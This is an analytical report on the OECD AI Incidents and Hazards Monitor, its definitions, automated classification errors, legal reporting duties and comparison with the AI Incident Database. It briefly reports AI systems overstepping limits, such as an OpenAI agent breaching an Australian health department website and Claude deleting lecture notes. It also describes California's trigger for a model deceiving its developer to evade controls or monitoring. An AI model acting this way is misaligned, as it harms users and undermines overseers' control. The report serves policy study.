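# The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as evidence for policy

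## What the monitor is and what it counts

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a free public database of news about harm from artificial intelligence. Software searches the world's press every day, and language models pick out the stories in which an AI system has caused harm or plausibly could. Each case becomes an entry with a summary, a date and a set of labels. AIM's front page showed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes AIM, is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly high-income democracies. It gathers statistics, compares national policies and negotiates common standards, but it does not regulate AI companies. One of those standards, a 2019 recommendation on AI, supplies AIM's definition of an AI system.

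The OECD released a beta version of AIM in 2023, when many governments were considering rules for AI but had little data on what AI had done to people. In its launch post, the OECD complained that harms were reported ad hoc, with no consistent method for recording them. It wanted AIM to give regulators real-time evidence about which risks had materialised and which types of system were responsible. It also wanted to prepare for a common way of reporting incidents across countries. In the same post, the OECD described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg", a caveat it has repeated since.

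According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD expert group on AI incidents started the monitor and is still developing it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. The group dates from January 2023, and its co-chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US standards agency NIST and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Some of the people who shaped the definitions therefore also worked for governments that might use them. The monitor's articles come from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service that groups stories about the same event.

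### The definitions

The group's first task was to define "incident". The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023), published that October, surveyed how existing standards and laws use the word. AIM went live at about the same time, roughly half a year before the OECD had a definition for it to apply. Perset and Aranda (2024) provided that definition in May 2024, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. They drew on more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments and classified events by whether harm has happened yet.

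The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Each term has a "serious" variant with a higher threshold.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
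| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, if the violation or breach is serious |
| Property, communities, environment | Harm to any of these | Serious harm to any of these |

A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an "AI disaster". An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may overwhelm its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means.

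The four categories are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Hate speech and disinformation fall under rights, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under property. Deliberate misuse counts as use. Training a model on copyrighted material can be an incident before anybody has used the model. The ordinary definition also sets no minimum size for the harm, so incidents of very different severity each add one to the total. One AIM entry from June 2026 records the death of a 13-year-old girl in British Columbia after social media algorithms repeatedly showed her self-harm and suicide content. Another, from November, records that Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later got back.

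To see the difference between an incident and a hazard, suppose a city uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency.

- **Harm done.** The system ranks a heart attack as minor, the ambulance comes late, and the caller spends extra weeks in hospital. This is an AI incident. If the caller dies, it is a serious one.
- **Harm narrowly avoided.** A dispatcher notices the low ranking and overrides it, and the ambulance arrives in time. This is an AI hazard, because Perset and Aranda explicitly place near misses there. (The AI Incident Database, a separate project with human editors, counts near harms as incidents.)
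- **A warning only.** Nothing has gone wrong, but a paramedics' union tells a newspaper that the system could misrank calls. This is also an AI hazard, as long as the risk is plausible.

I would have given near misses and warnings separate labels, because a near miss is something that happened with a system in use, while a warning is someone's opinion about what a system might do.

 

News coverage also favours warnings, which come with a spokesperson and a quotation, over near misses, which may never become public. On 10 November 2026, six of the sixteen newest entries on AIM's front page were hazards. All six were warnings, forecasts or policy disputes, such as a German official's prediction of job losses and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and none was a near miss. Sixteen entries are a tiny sample, but they are a reason to check some entries before treating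 AIM's hazard count as a count of near misses.

### The common reporting framework

After defining the terms, the OECD set out what an incident report should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal of product recalls, the AI Incident Database and AIM itself. The framework keeps the 10 criteria that appear in at least three of these schemes and adds 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

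Nine of the 29 cover basic facts about the incident and the person reporting it, and four cover the harm. The others deal with the people affected, the economic setting, the training data, the model, the system's task and degree of autonomy, and any action taken afterwards. Only seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
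- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are optional, so a report can satisfy the framework without identifying which product failed or where. Perset and colleagues kept the list of mandatory fields short to make reporting easier, but they allow national authorities to require more. The framework sets a format for data and does not require anyone to report. It is meant to complement national reporting schemes.

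The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview describes AIM as a "reality check" on whether the definitions and the framework work in practice. AIM's entries already use many of the framework's labels, including harm type, industry, affected stakeholders and level of autonomy.

The check has produced some questionable entries. In June 2026 the OECD's AIM listed as a hazard a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people in danger of drowning. The generated explanation was that the system could prevent harm or, if it failed, lead to it. In November AIM labelled as an incident a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs. The stated reason was that the cuts violated labour rights, but Qantas had not yet made them, and redundancies do not in themselves break labour law. Such entries are partly the result of errors by the language model. But the words "could plausibly lead to"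 also set no threshold of probability, and almost any AI system could fail in a way that hurts someone.

### How the definitions compare with legal duties to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents cover a much narrower set of events than the OECD definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares that definition with Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act and with SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable "frontier" models.

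| | AIM | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Nobody; software collects news | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Any AI incident or hazard | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Events before any harm | Included | Excluded | Included in one case |
| Deadline | None | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
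| Duty in effect, December 2026 | No duty | Not yet | Yes |

The European trigger closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident because Perset and Aranda aligned their wording with the draft Act. Unlike the OECD definition, the Act covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if it isn't serious, and doesn't separately mention labour and intellectual property law.

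California defines its trigger differently, with four cases. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts the same definition.

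In the emergency-call example, Article 73 would require a report if the caller died, because the Act treats ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use. It would not require one for the near miss or the union's warning. SB 53 would probably not cover any of the three versions.

The European reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act has not started. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 73 itself. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore date the duty from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August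 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate European duty has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

The duty took effect in California in January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, as described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

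### Why news monitoring cannot replace those reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out the choices that define a reporting system, including who must report and to whom, how the authority enforces that duty, and what happens after a report arrives. AIM has no equivalent of these. An event enters AIM only if a journalist learns of it and an editor runs the story, and no authority has to act on the entry.

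The missing information matters most for the events that worry regulators of frontier models. If a model deceived its developer during internal use, the first evidence would probably be in the developer's own logs. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers screen inputs and outputs in real time and review the logs later. They argue that finding a cause requires records of what users and AI agents did and of changes to permissions and safeguards; news stories seldom contain this information.

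Company monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are visible only to those who suffer them, and the press may hear of these before the developer does.

AIM also has the advantage of being public. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The state will begin publishing annual summaries by January 2027, but they will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved, Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters. Researchers outside government will have little official data to check AIM against for some time.

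### What the OECD vouches for

The OECD makes more modest claims about AIM than many people who quote it. In June 2026, the OECD's front page for AIM described it as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources". By November, the OECD was calling it an "Automated media discourse monitor", which is more accurate because AIM records what the press reports about AI harm. Both versions of the page were labelled "Beta", three years after the launch.

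The front page also carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. In its methodology disclosures, the OECD says that it "does not independently verify" third-party information, that entries may contain errors and omissions, and that including an article is not an endorsement. A sentence that begins "The OECD has found 500 incidents of..." therefore misattributes the claim. It would be safer to write that AIM's software classified 500 news events as incidents.

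The OECD has long planned to add evidence other than news reports. Perset and colleagues wanted people to submit incidents directly, using the 29 criteria, which would test the framework and reduce AIM's dependence on the press. In early December 2026 the methodology page still described open submissions as "being developed" and listed court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities among the next steps. In November the front page credited only one data source, Event Registry.

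## How a news story becomes an entry, and where errors enter

A story passes through five automated steps before it enters AIM, and the OECD's methodology page doesn't mention a person checking the result at any of them. Each step can introduce its own kind of error. Users can spot some of these errors on AIM's website, but others aren't visible there.

### Retrieval and classification

Event Registry calls each group of articles an "event" and tags it with concepts. Each day, AIM retrieves about 1,000 events whose tags relate to AI, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".

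This step can lose stories that never mention AI. If a newspaper reports that "a computer error" stopped a family's benefits, Event Registry may not give the story an AI tag, and an untagged story never reaches the later steps. Nothing in AIM would show that the story is missing, so the only way to test for such gaps is to search AIM for cases known from other sources, such as court judgments.

Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, using the summaries that Event Registry supplies. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, first discards events that seem unrelated. The larger GPT-4o classifies the rest. AIM doesn't list the discarded events, so users cannot tell if the small model discards a real incident.

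Wrongly accepted stories are easier to catch, because every entry includes a generated explanation of its label. In April 2026, the OECD's AIM listed an incident in which a South Korean brokerage's AI system had blocked suspicious transactions. The explanation was that preventing a financial loss "qualifies as harm to property". AIM also listed an incident in which the London police had used Palantir software to uncover corruption among officers, although the officers, not the software, had caused the harm.

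### The vote among articles

The models next classify each article in the event, this time using the article itself, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident has three articles. The models classify two as hazards, so AIM relabels the event a hazard.

Deciding by majority vote across articles corrects some mistakes the models make when they work from a short summary, but it can also hide harm. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. A local paper reports the injury, and two national papers use the case to ask whether such robots are safe. If the models classify the two national articles as warnings, the majority makes the event a hazard, and the injury is left out of the incident count. To catch this, a user has to open the articles behind any hazard whose summary mentions an injury or a loss.

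The OECD doesn't explain how AIM resolves a tied vote, which matters for events with only two articles. It also doesn't say whether articles classified as unrelated count in the vote, only that AIM drops an event if none of its articles supports either label.

### Summaries and labels

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in labels such as country, harm type and affected stakeholders. It uses three articles from different outlets, and AIM chooses them by each outlet's ranking in its own country. AIM generates this text only once, when it adds the entry, so a newspaper's later correction will not change the summary.

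Some of these details are wrong. An entry that the OECD dated 27 November 2026 describes a surge in South Korean data breaches in "the first ten months of 2023". Another entry, from 9 November, places recent exam cheating with smart glasses in 2023. The articles probably said "this year" and the model supplied the wrong year. A mismatch between the year in a summary and the entry's date is a good reason to open the source.

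A correct label can also mislead. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined 600 American entries that an older version of AIM had tagged as affecting workers. The tag covered both people whose work AI was replacing and engineers under pressure to build AI. Of the 600 entries, 35% were only future threats, compared with 25% in AIM as a whole. Citing all 600 as cases of harm to workers would therefore have been wrong for at least a third of them.

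The harm labels have the same problem. In December 2026, the OECD's AIM tagged Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn's warning about human extinction as "Physical (death)". A search for AI-related deaths that includes hazards will therefore return his warning alongside real deaths. Three of the 20 newest entries had no harm type, so a search by harm type would miss them.

### Merging and the four-day window

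In the last step, AIM checks whether it already has an entry for the event. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then uses cosine similarity, a measure of how close two embeddings are, to find the ten existing entries closest in meaning. AIM then uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

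AIM can list one event as two entries or combine unrelated events in one. On 4 December 2026, it listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, under the titles "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". In April, a single AIM entry combined videos that manipulated elderly people in China into spending money with an unrelated fake video of a collapsing building.

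Duplicates and composite narratives (articles about a pattern or trend, recorded as if they were one incident) can greatly inflate counts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed both.

Many duplicates arise because AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Four days is enough to cover a car crash, but a death that leads to a lawsuit, a trial and a settlement can make news for years, and each stage may produce a new entry.

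For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026. In November, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator in response, and the OECD's AIM listed the announcement as an incident dated 10 November. According to the entry's explanation, the regulator was a response to an earlier event, but the announcement still counted as an incident because the breach had caused harm. A monthly chart would therefore show the harm from the June breach in November.

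*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIM with two human-edited databases to compare AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. For incidents where both dates were known, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after in a quarter of cases. These figures cover all three databases, so the delay in AIM alone may differ.

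### The change of method in November 2024

AIM adopted this pipeline in November 2024. Before that, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a smaller model trained for the task looked for single sentences that linked two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, to an AI incident. Under the earlier definitions, an incident could include a "deviation from expected performance", and a simple statistical formula for credit scores counted as AI.

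A rise or fall in the count across November 2024 may therefore come from the new method. The OECD is relabelling older entries to make the series consistent, but in early December 2026 it still described this work as under way, in the same words as on its September 2025 page. Until the relabelling is finished, the count for a month in 2023 may depend on when someone looks it up. Users can test this by running the same search for an old period twice, a few weeks apart.

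### Gaps in the documentation

AIM's methodology page is out of date. It puts AIM's daily output at "around 10" incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. The second figure is closer to the current pace. AIM's total rose from about 19,438 on 27 November to about 19,660 on 5 December 2026, or roughly 28 a day. Between late April and 10 November, the average was about 22 a day.

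How much news the monitor draws on is also unclear. The methodology page refers to 150,000 articles a day, while the OECD's launch post referred to 150,000 news sources.

A more serious gap is that the page lists only incident, hazard and unrelated as categories. The explanations on AIM's website also include "Complementary Information", which seems to mean updates on past incidents or responses to them, and "Beneficial Use", which seems to mean AI that prevents harm from another source. "Complementary Information" was already in use in April 2026. "Beneficial Use" appears in explanations from November but in none of the 16 newest entries from late April.

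If AIM added "Beneficial Use" between those dates, stories like the one about the brokerage's fraud detection would have counted as incidents in spring but probably not in autumn. That would be a second break in the time series, with no published date.

The models may have changed too. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so at least two of the steps that the OECD dates to November 2024 could not have used it at first.

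### Checking 20 entries by hand

The 20 newest entries on AIM's front page in early December 2026 show how these errors accumulate. They cover only 4 and 5 December and are an illustration, not a random sample.

Twelve of the 20 are hazards, and none of these is a near miss. They include warnings by Bill Gates, Tallinn and Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6. Five come from the worry that AI could break widely used encryption. Two of these are the Bitcoin entries, and the others cover a fund set up by the crypto exchange Binance, a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, and the cost of security upgrades at banks.

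The other eight are incidents:

| Entry | Problem |
|---|---|
| A South Korean student cheats in exams using AI | None obvious |
| A Vietnamese fabric seller copies a designer's work using ChatGPT | None obvious |
| AI-written phishing emails increase in Hungary | Composite narrative |
| AI-enabled fraud costs Brazil up to R$57.8 billion a year | Composite narrative |
| China issues rules on insider trading that cover trading algorithms | A new regulation |
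| A romance scammer in Taiwan uses AI-generated photos | Bank staff and police stopped the scam before any loss |
| The EU prepares to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic | Follow-up to earlier incidents |
| US officials allegedly obstruct investigations into chip smuggling | No AI system caused the harm |

Only two of the eight clearly describe a single event in which somebody used AI and harm followed. The Taiwanese scam is the only near miss among the 20 entries, and AIM wrongly classified it as an incident. The OECD's definitions make near misses hazards, and the explanation itself describes the harm as "narrowly averted".

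The six problem entries still contain useful information. The Brazilian entry may describe far more harm than the two sound entries combined. But it covers a national total, so counting it as one incident makes little sense.

### How accurate is the classification?

The OECD has published accuracy figures only for the method it abandoned in 2024. We found no error rate for the current pipeline from the OECD or independent researchers.

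The OECD reported that 89% of the items the old method flagged were real incidents (precision) and that it found 90% of the real incidents in the test (recall). The method did worse at describing incidents. On a score that combines precision and recall, it reached 76% for the level of harm, 67% for the groups harmed and 57% for the type of harm.

Even the detection figures would have overstated performance in daily use, because many of the few hundred test examples were real incidents, which are rare in the news. Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards. A model with 90% recall finds 18. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the other 980, it adds about 10 false entries, so more than a third of the day's entries are false. The same arithmetic applies to the current models, whose error rates are unknown.

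*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents built from multilingual news, includes benchmark data for classifying events, matching reports of the same incident and labelling risks. The OECD could likewise make AIM's methods easier to test by having people label a few hundred randomly chosen events, including rejected ones, and publishing the results.

### The case for automation

Using software instead of human editors was still a reasonable choice for the OECD. About 1,000 AI events a day is a lot for people to read, and AIM picks up stories within days from countries that an English-speaking team could easily overlook. The 20 December entries, for example, include cases from Vietnam, Hungary, Brazil and South Korea.

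Automation also makes it possible to reclassify old data when definitions change. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives this and the growing volume of incidents as reasons to use language models, provided the quality is acceptable. The OECD is using automation to relabel its older entries.

Newer models can also do this kind of work well with detailed instructions. Allmendinger and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 label incidents from a written codebook and support every label with a quotation. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder reached 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that better models and instructions could fix many of the errors above, but it isn't evidence that AIM is accurate, since AIM's documented models are much older.

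AIM's written explanations make its mistakes much easier to find than they would be if it showed only labels. Every problem in the table above is visible from the summary and explanation alone. The explanations are less useful for confirming that an entry is right, because they also come from a model and can repeat its misreading of an article.

### Cleaning a download

Anyone counting AIM entries should clean them first. The routine below draws on the procedure of Allmendinger and colleagues, who published the instructions they gave the models. A few hundred entries can be cleaned by hand.

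1. **Save the search.** Record the date, the filters and AIM's total. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM has no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, so a larger search has to be split into shorter periods.
2. **Keep only harm that has happened.** Read the summary and explanation, and ask whether somebody was harmed and whether an AI system was part of the cause. Put near misses in a separate list, whatever label AIM gave them.
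3. **Set aside composite narratives.** Do the same with surveys, new laws and forecasts. They can provide context, but they don't belong in a count of events.
4. **Group entries about the same event.** Allmendinger and colleagues compared entries with similar wording that were dated within 45 days of each other. They treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, so it also helps to search the whole period for the names of the people and companies involved. When in doubt, keep entries apart, because a wrong merge makes a real incident disappear.
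5. **Correct the dates.** Use the date on which the harm began, if the articles give one. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish it for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, so mark the remaining dates as publication dates.
6. **Check the sorting.** Ask a second person to sort a random sample without seeing the first person's decisions. Publish how often they agreed and how many entries each step removed.

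## Choosing between the monitor and the AI Incident Database

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) manually do much of the data cleaning that AIM leaves to its users. They read each submission, decide whether it describes an incident, and add later articles about the same incident to the existing entry. AIID is therefore much smaller, and its contents depend heavily on what a few people have had time to look for.

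### How the AIID works

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs it with engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, an American research group. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the idea came partly from cybersecurity, where a shared catalogue gives known software flaws permanent numbers. AIID incidents also have permanent numbers, so two people discussing Incident 101 know they mean the same case.

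Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Most submissions are news articles, but people also send legal filings, academic papers and social media posts.

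The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors, Sean McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with more than half of all submissions (902 new incidents and 3,336 reports). The number of recorded incidents could therefore fall in a month when Atherton is busy with something else, even if AI harm does not.

The AI Incident Database's editors define an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The word "alleged" matters when citing an entry, because the editors don't claim to have established what happened. Their titles often include "reportedly" or "purportedly", and anyone quoting a title should keep those words.

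The AIID's definition of an incident includes "near harm", such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. It therefore also includes some events that the OECD classes as hazards. In September 2026, the OECD's AIM listed as a hazard a case in Argentina in which a 15-year-old had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack before police raided his home. The AIID's definition would probably make that an incident.

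The AIID puts warnings in a separate category, "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), after a backlog had built up. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but none described the system misidentifying a Palestinian. The editors didn't want to call these reports incidents or discard them. Paeth and colleagues plan to bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards".

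Outside groups have added several sets of labels, called taxonomies, to the AIID. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm and separates tangible from intangible harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes the technical cause and marks whether it is known or only likely. In 2024 the CSET labels covered 214 of more than 750 incidents and the second set covered 188, so a search using either set would have missed most of the database.

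In 2025 the AI Incident Database published labels that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had assigned to every incident, including severity scores for ten types of harm. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology now hosts this work as the AI Incident Tracker. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. A user who filters the AIID by severity therefore relies on a language model, much as an AIM user does.

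### Deciding what one incident is

Even with human editors, it can be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, and some of their children went into foster care. It isn't clear when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm ended. The AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, but an editor could reasonably have made one for each family.

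A translation tool or chatbot can also fail thousands of people in the same way, which is too many cases for editors to log individually. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors can file variants under the original incident.

Incidents in the AI Incident Database vary widely in how much they cover. Incident 711 is a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. Incidents 1515 and 1516 are two sets of fake airport videos about the Kosovan politician Albin Kurti, one showing voters who support him and the other voters who oppose him.

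Some harms have no identifiable victim. For example, the AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues concede that such cases are among the hardest to compare with others.

The editors also lack facts that might change an entry, such as how many people a system affected or whether the harm would have happened without it. Sometimes the developer doesn't know either, because the logs are incomplete or lost. Paeth and colleagues expect some of these gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report.

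### The two databases side by side

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Source | News articles from Event Registry | Submissions, mostly news, plus some legal filings, papers and posts |
| Selection | Language models | Human editors |
| Near misses | Hazards | Incidents |
| Warnings | Hazards | Issues, kept separately |
| Size, spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Recent pace | 22 to 28 entries a day | About 11 incidents a week |
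| Duplicates | Many, because entries accept new articles for only four days | Fewer, because editors add later articles to existing incidents |
| Labels | Generated for nearly all entries | Human labels for a minority, model labels for the rest |
| Languages | Automatic collection from many countries | Depends on volunteers and on editors' searches |
| Speed | Usually days after publication | Days to years after the event |
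| Download | 100 results at a time | The complete database |

The AIID's reports in 2024 came from about 1,200 websites, by Paeth and colleagues' count, while the monitor draws on 150,000 news sources, according to the OECD's launch post.

The AIID's smaller selection also follows its editors' interests. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led to a search of the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and this also applies to the cluster of robotaxi incidents in the same batch.

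### Why ten times the entries is not ten times the harm

In spring 2026 AIM had ten times as many entries as the AIID. The ratio was about the same in September, when AIM had about 17,048 and the AIID's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached Incident 1697. But 37% of AIM's spring entries were hazards, and counting only incidents lowers the ratio to about six to one.

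Duplicates and composite narratives account for some of what remains. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases among them. They found 12 matches for 2025 when they searched the AIID for the same topic, so the raw ratio was again about six to one. Those 12 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite narratives.

The AIID is the smaller database, but it had six individual cases on this topic, twice as many as AIM. Nine cases are too few to show that this holds in general, and the comparison may slightly favour the AIID. The AIID cases could include suicidal thoughts without self-harm, and the researchers had narrowed the AIM search using AIM's generated labels, which are sometimes wrong. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AIM captures ten times as much harm.

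The amount of harm behind each entry also varies. A language model estimated that the AIID's 12 matches represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two of the composite narratives, one of which covers OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Leaving out those two entries would remove almost all of the estimated harm while barely changing the number of incidents.

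### A test on harm to workers

Ledford tried to use both databases to find out how AI affects workers in the United States. On 1 August 2024, Ledford searched AIM for American incidents since January 2023 that listed workers among the people affected. The search returned the 600 entries discussed earlier, with 6,744 news articles between them. The share of entries that were only future threats ranged from 24% in education to 69% in healthcare.

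The AIID had no filter for incidents involving workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their 3,545 articles for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The searches matched 126 incidents, and Ledford kept 57 after sorting them by hand. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about work, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, partly because that word also appears in stories about consumer settlements.

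The totals of 600 and 57 are not comparable, because Ledford sorted the AIID's incidents by hand but not the monitor's. The sorting removed harms that had not happened, management disputes at AI companies and most deepfakes.

Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed and reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers. AIM had only one relevant label, "workers", and the AIID's labels mostly left out the people whose work AI was replacing. Both databases also reflected how journalists had framed the incidents. When Amazon's experimental hiring tool discriminated against women, some articles blamed sexist data while others presented such algorithms as better than human judgement. Ledford also doubted that incident reports suit this subject at all, because someone must first decide which disruptions to working life count as harm.

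The AIM results come from the method that the OECD replaced three months later, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem with the label remains. Of 20 entries on an AIM results page from September 2026, two list workers as affected. One reports that sudden braking and abrupt manoeuvres by robotaxis injured more than two dozen test drivers. The other reports that the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned of possible job cuts.

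Ledford's verdict seems right for readers who want totals, but too harsh for those who want examples. The 57 sorted incidents come with 533 articles, which give a labour ministry a good start in deciding which uses of AI at work to investigate.

### A study that pools the databases

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined AIM and the AIID with a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, to study harm to children. The study included an incident if AI played a material part, at least one person affected was under 18, and the report had enough detail to classify the harm and the failure behind it. It removed duplicates and pure speculation but kept and flagged cases where serious harm was credible but unconfirmed.

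Of the 1,331 incidents that remained, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. This is some evidence that AIM's coverage is wider, at least on this subject. But Jiao and colleagues warn that the databases may still record related events separately. The AIID's count may also understate its coverage, because an incident found in two databases should appear only once in the pooled set.

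Two researchers labelled each incident with one harm to the child, one harm to society and the failure most directly responsible. Harm to dignity or identity was the most common harm to the child, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total.

The main failure in 779 incidents was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product. For instance, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Misuse accounted for 297 incidents, and faults in the model's behaviour for only 196. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often reported for children.

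That conclusion depends on the failure labels, which are the weaker part of the data. On a sample of 150 incidents, the researchers' agreement about failures was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. Agreement on the type of harm was somewhat better, at 0.73.

Allowing only one main failure per incident also leaves out much of what went wrong. When a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers classified this as a reliability failure, a label that doesn't show that nobody had checked the alert before the police responded.

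Jiao and colleagues say that their counts do not show how common each harm is among children. Fake nude images lead to police reports and headlines, while a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely does. They did not record the country of each incident, so they cannot compare regions. No incident includes a child's own account.

Trends in the dataset need extra caution because 86% of the incidents come from AIM. The most frequent failure, using AI in ways that break the norms of a setting, peaked in 2024 and 2025, and the OECD changed AIM's method in the middle of that period. The dataset is public, so other researchers could check whether the peak also appears in the 188 incidents from the other two sources.

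### Which source to use

AIM is the better choice for early warning because it usually picks up a story within days, while the AIID can take years. In September 2026, for example, the AIID added a Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of a licence-plate reader, which the local press had reported in 2022. Anyone using AIM this way should read the hazards as well as the incidents, since AIM classes near misses as hazards, and read the articles behind an entry before acting on it.

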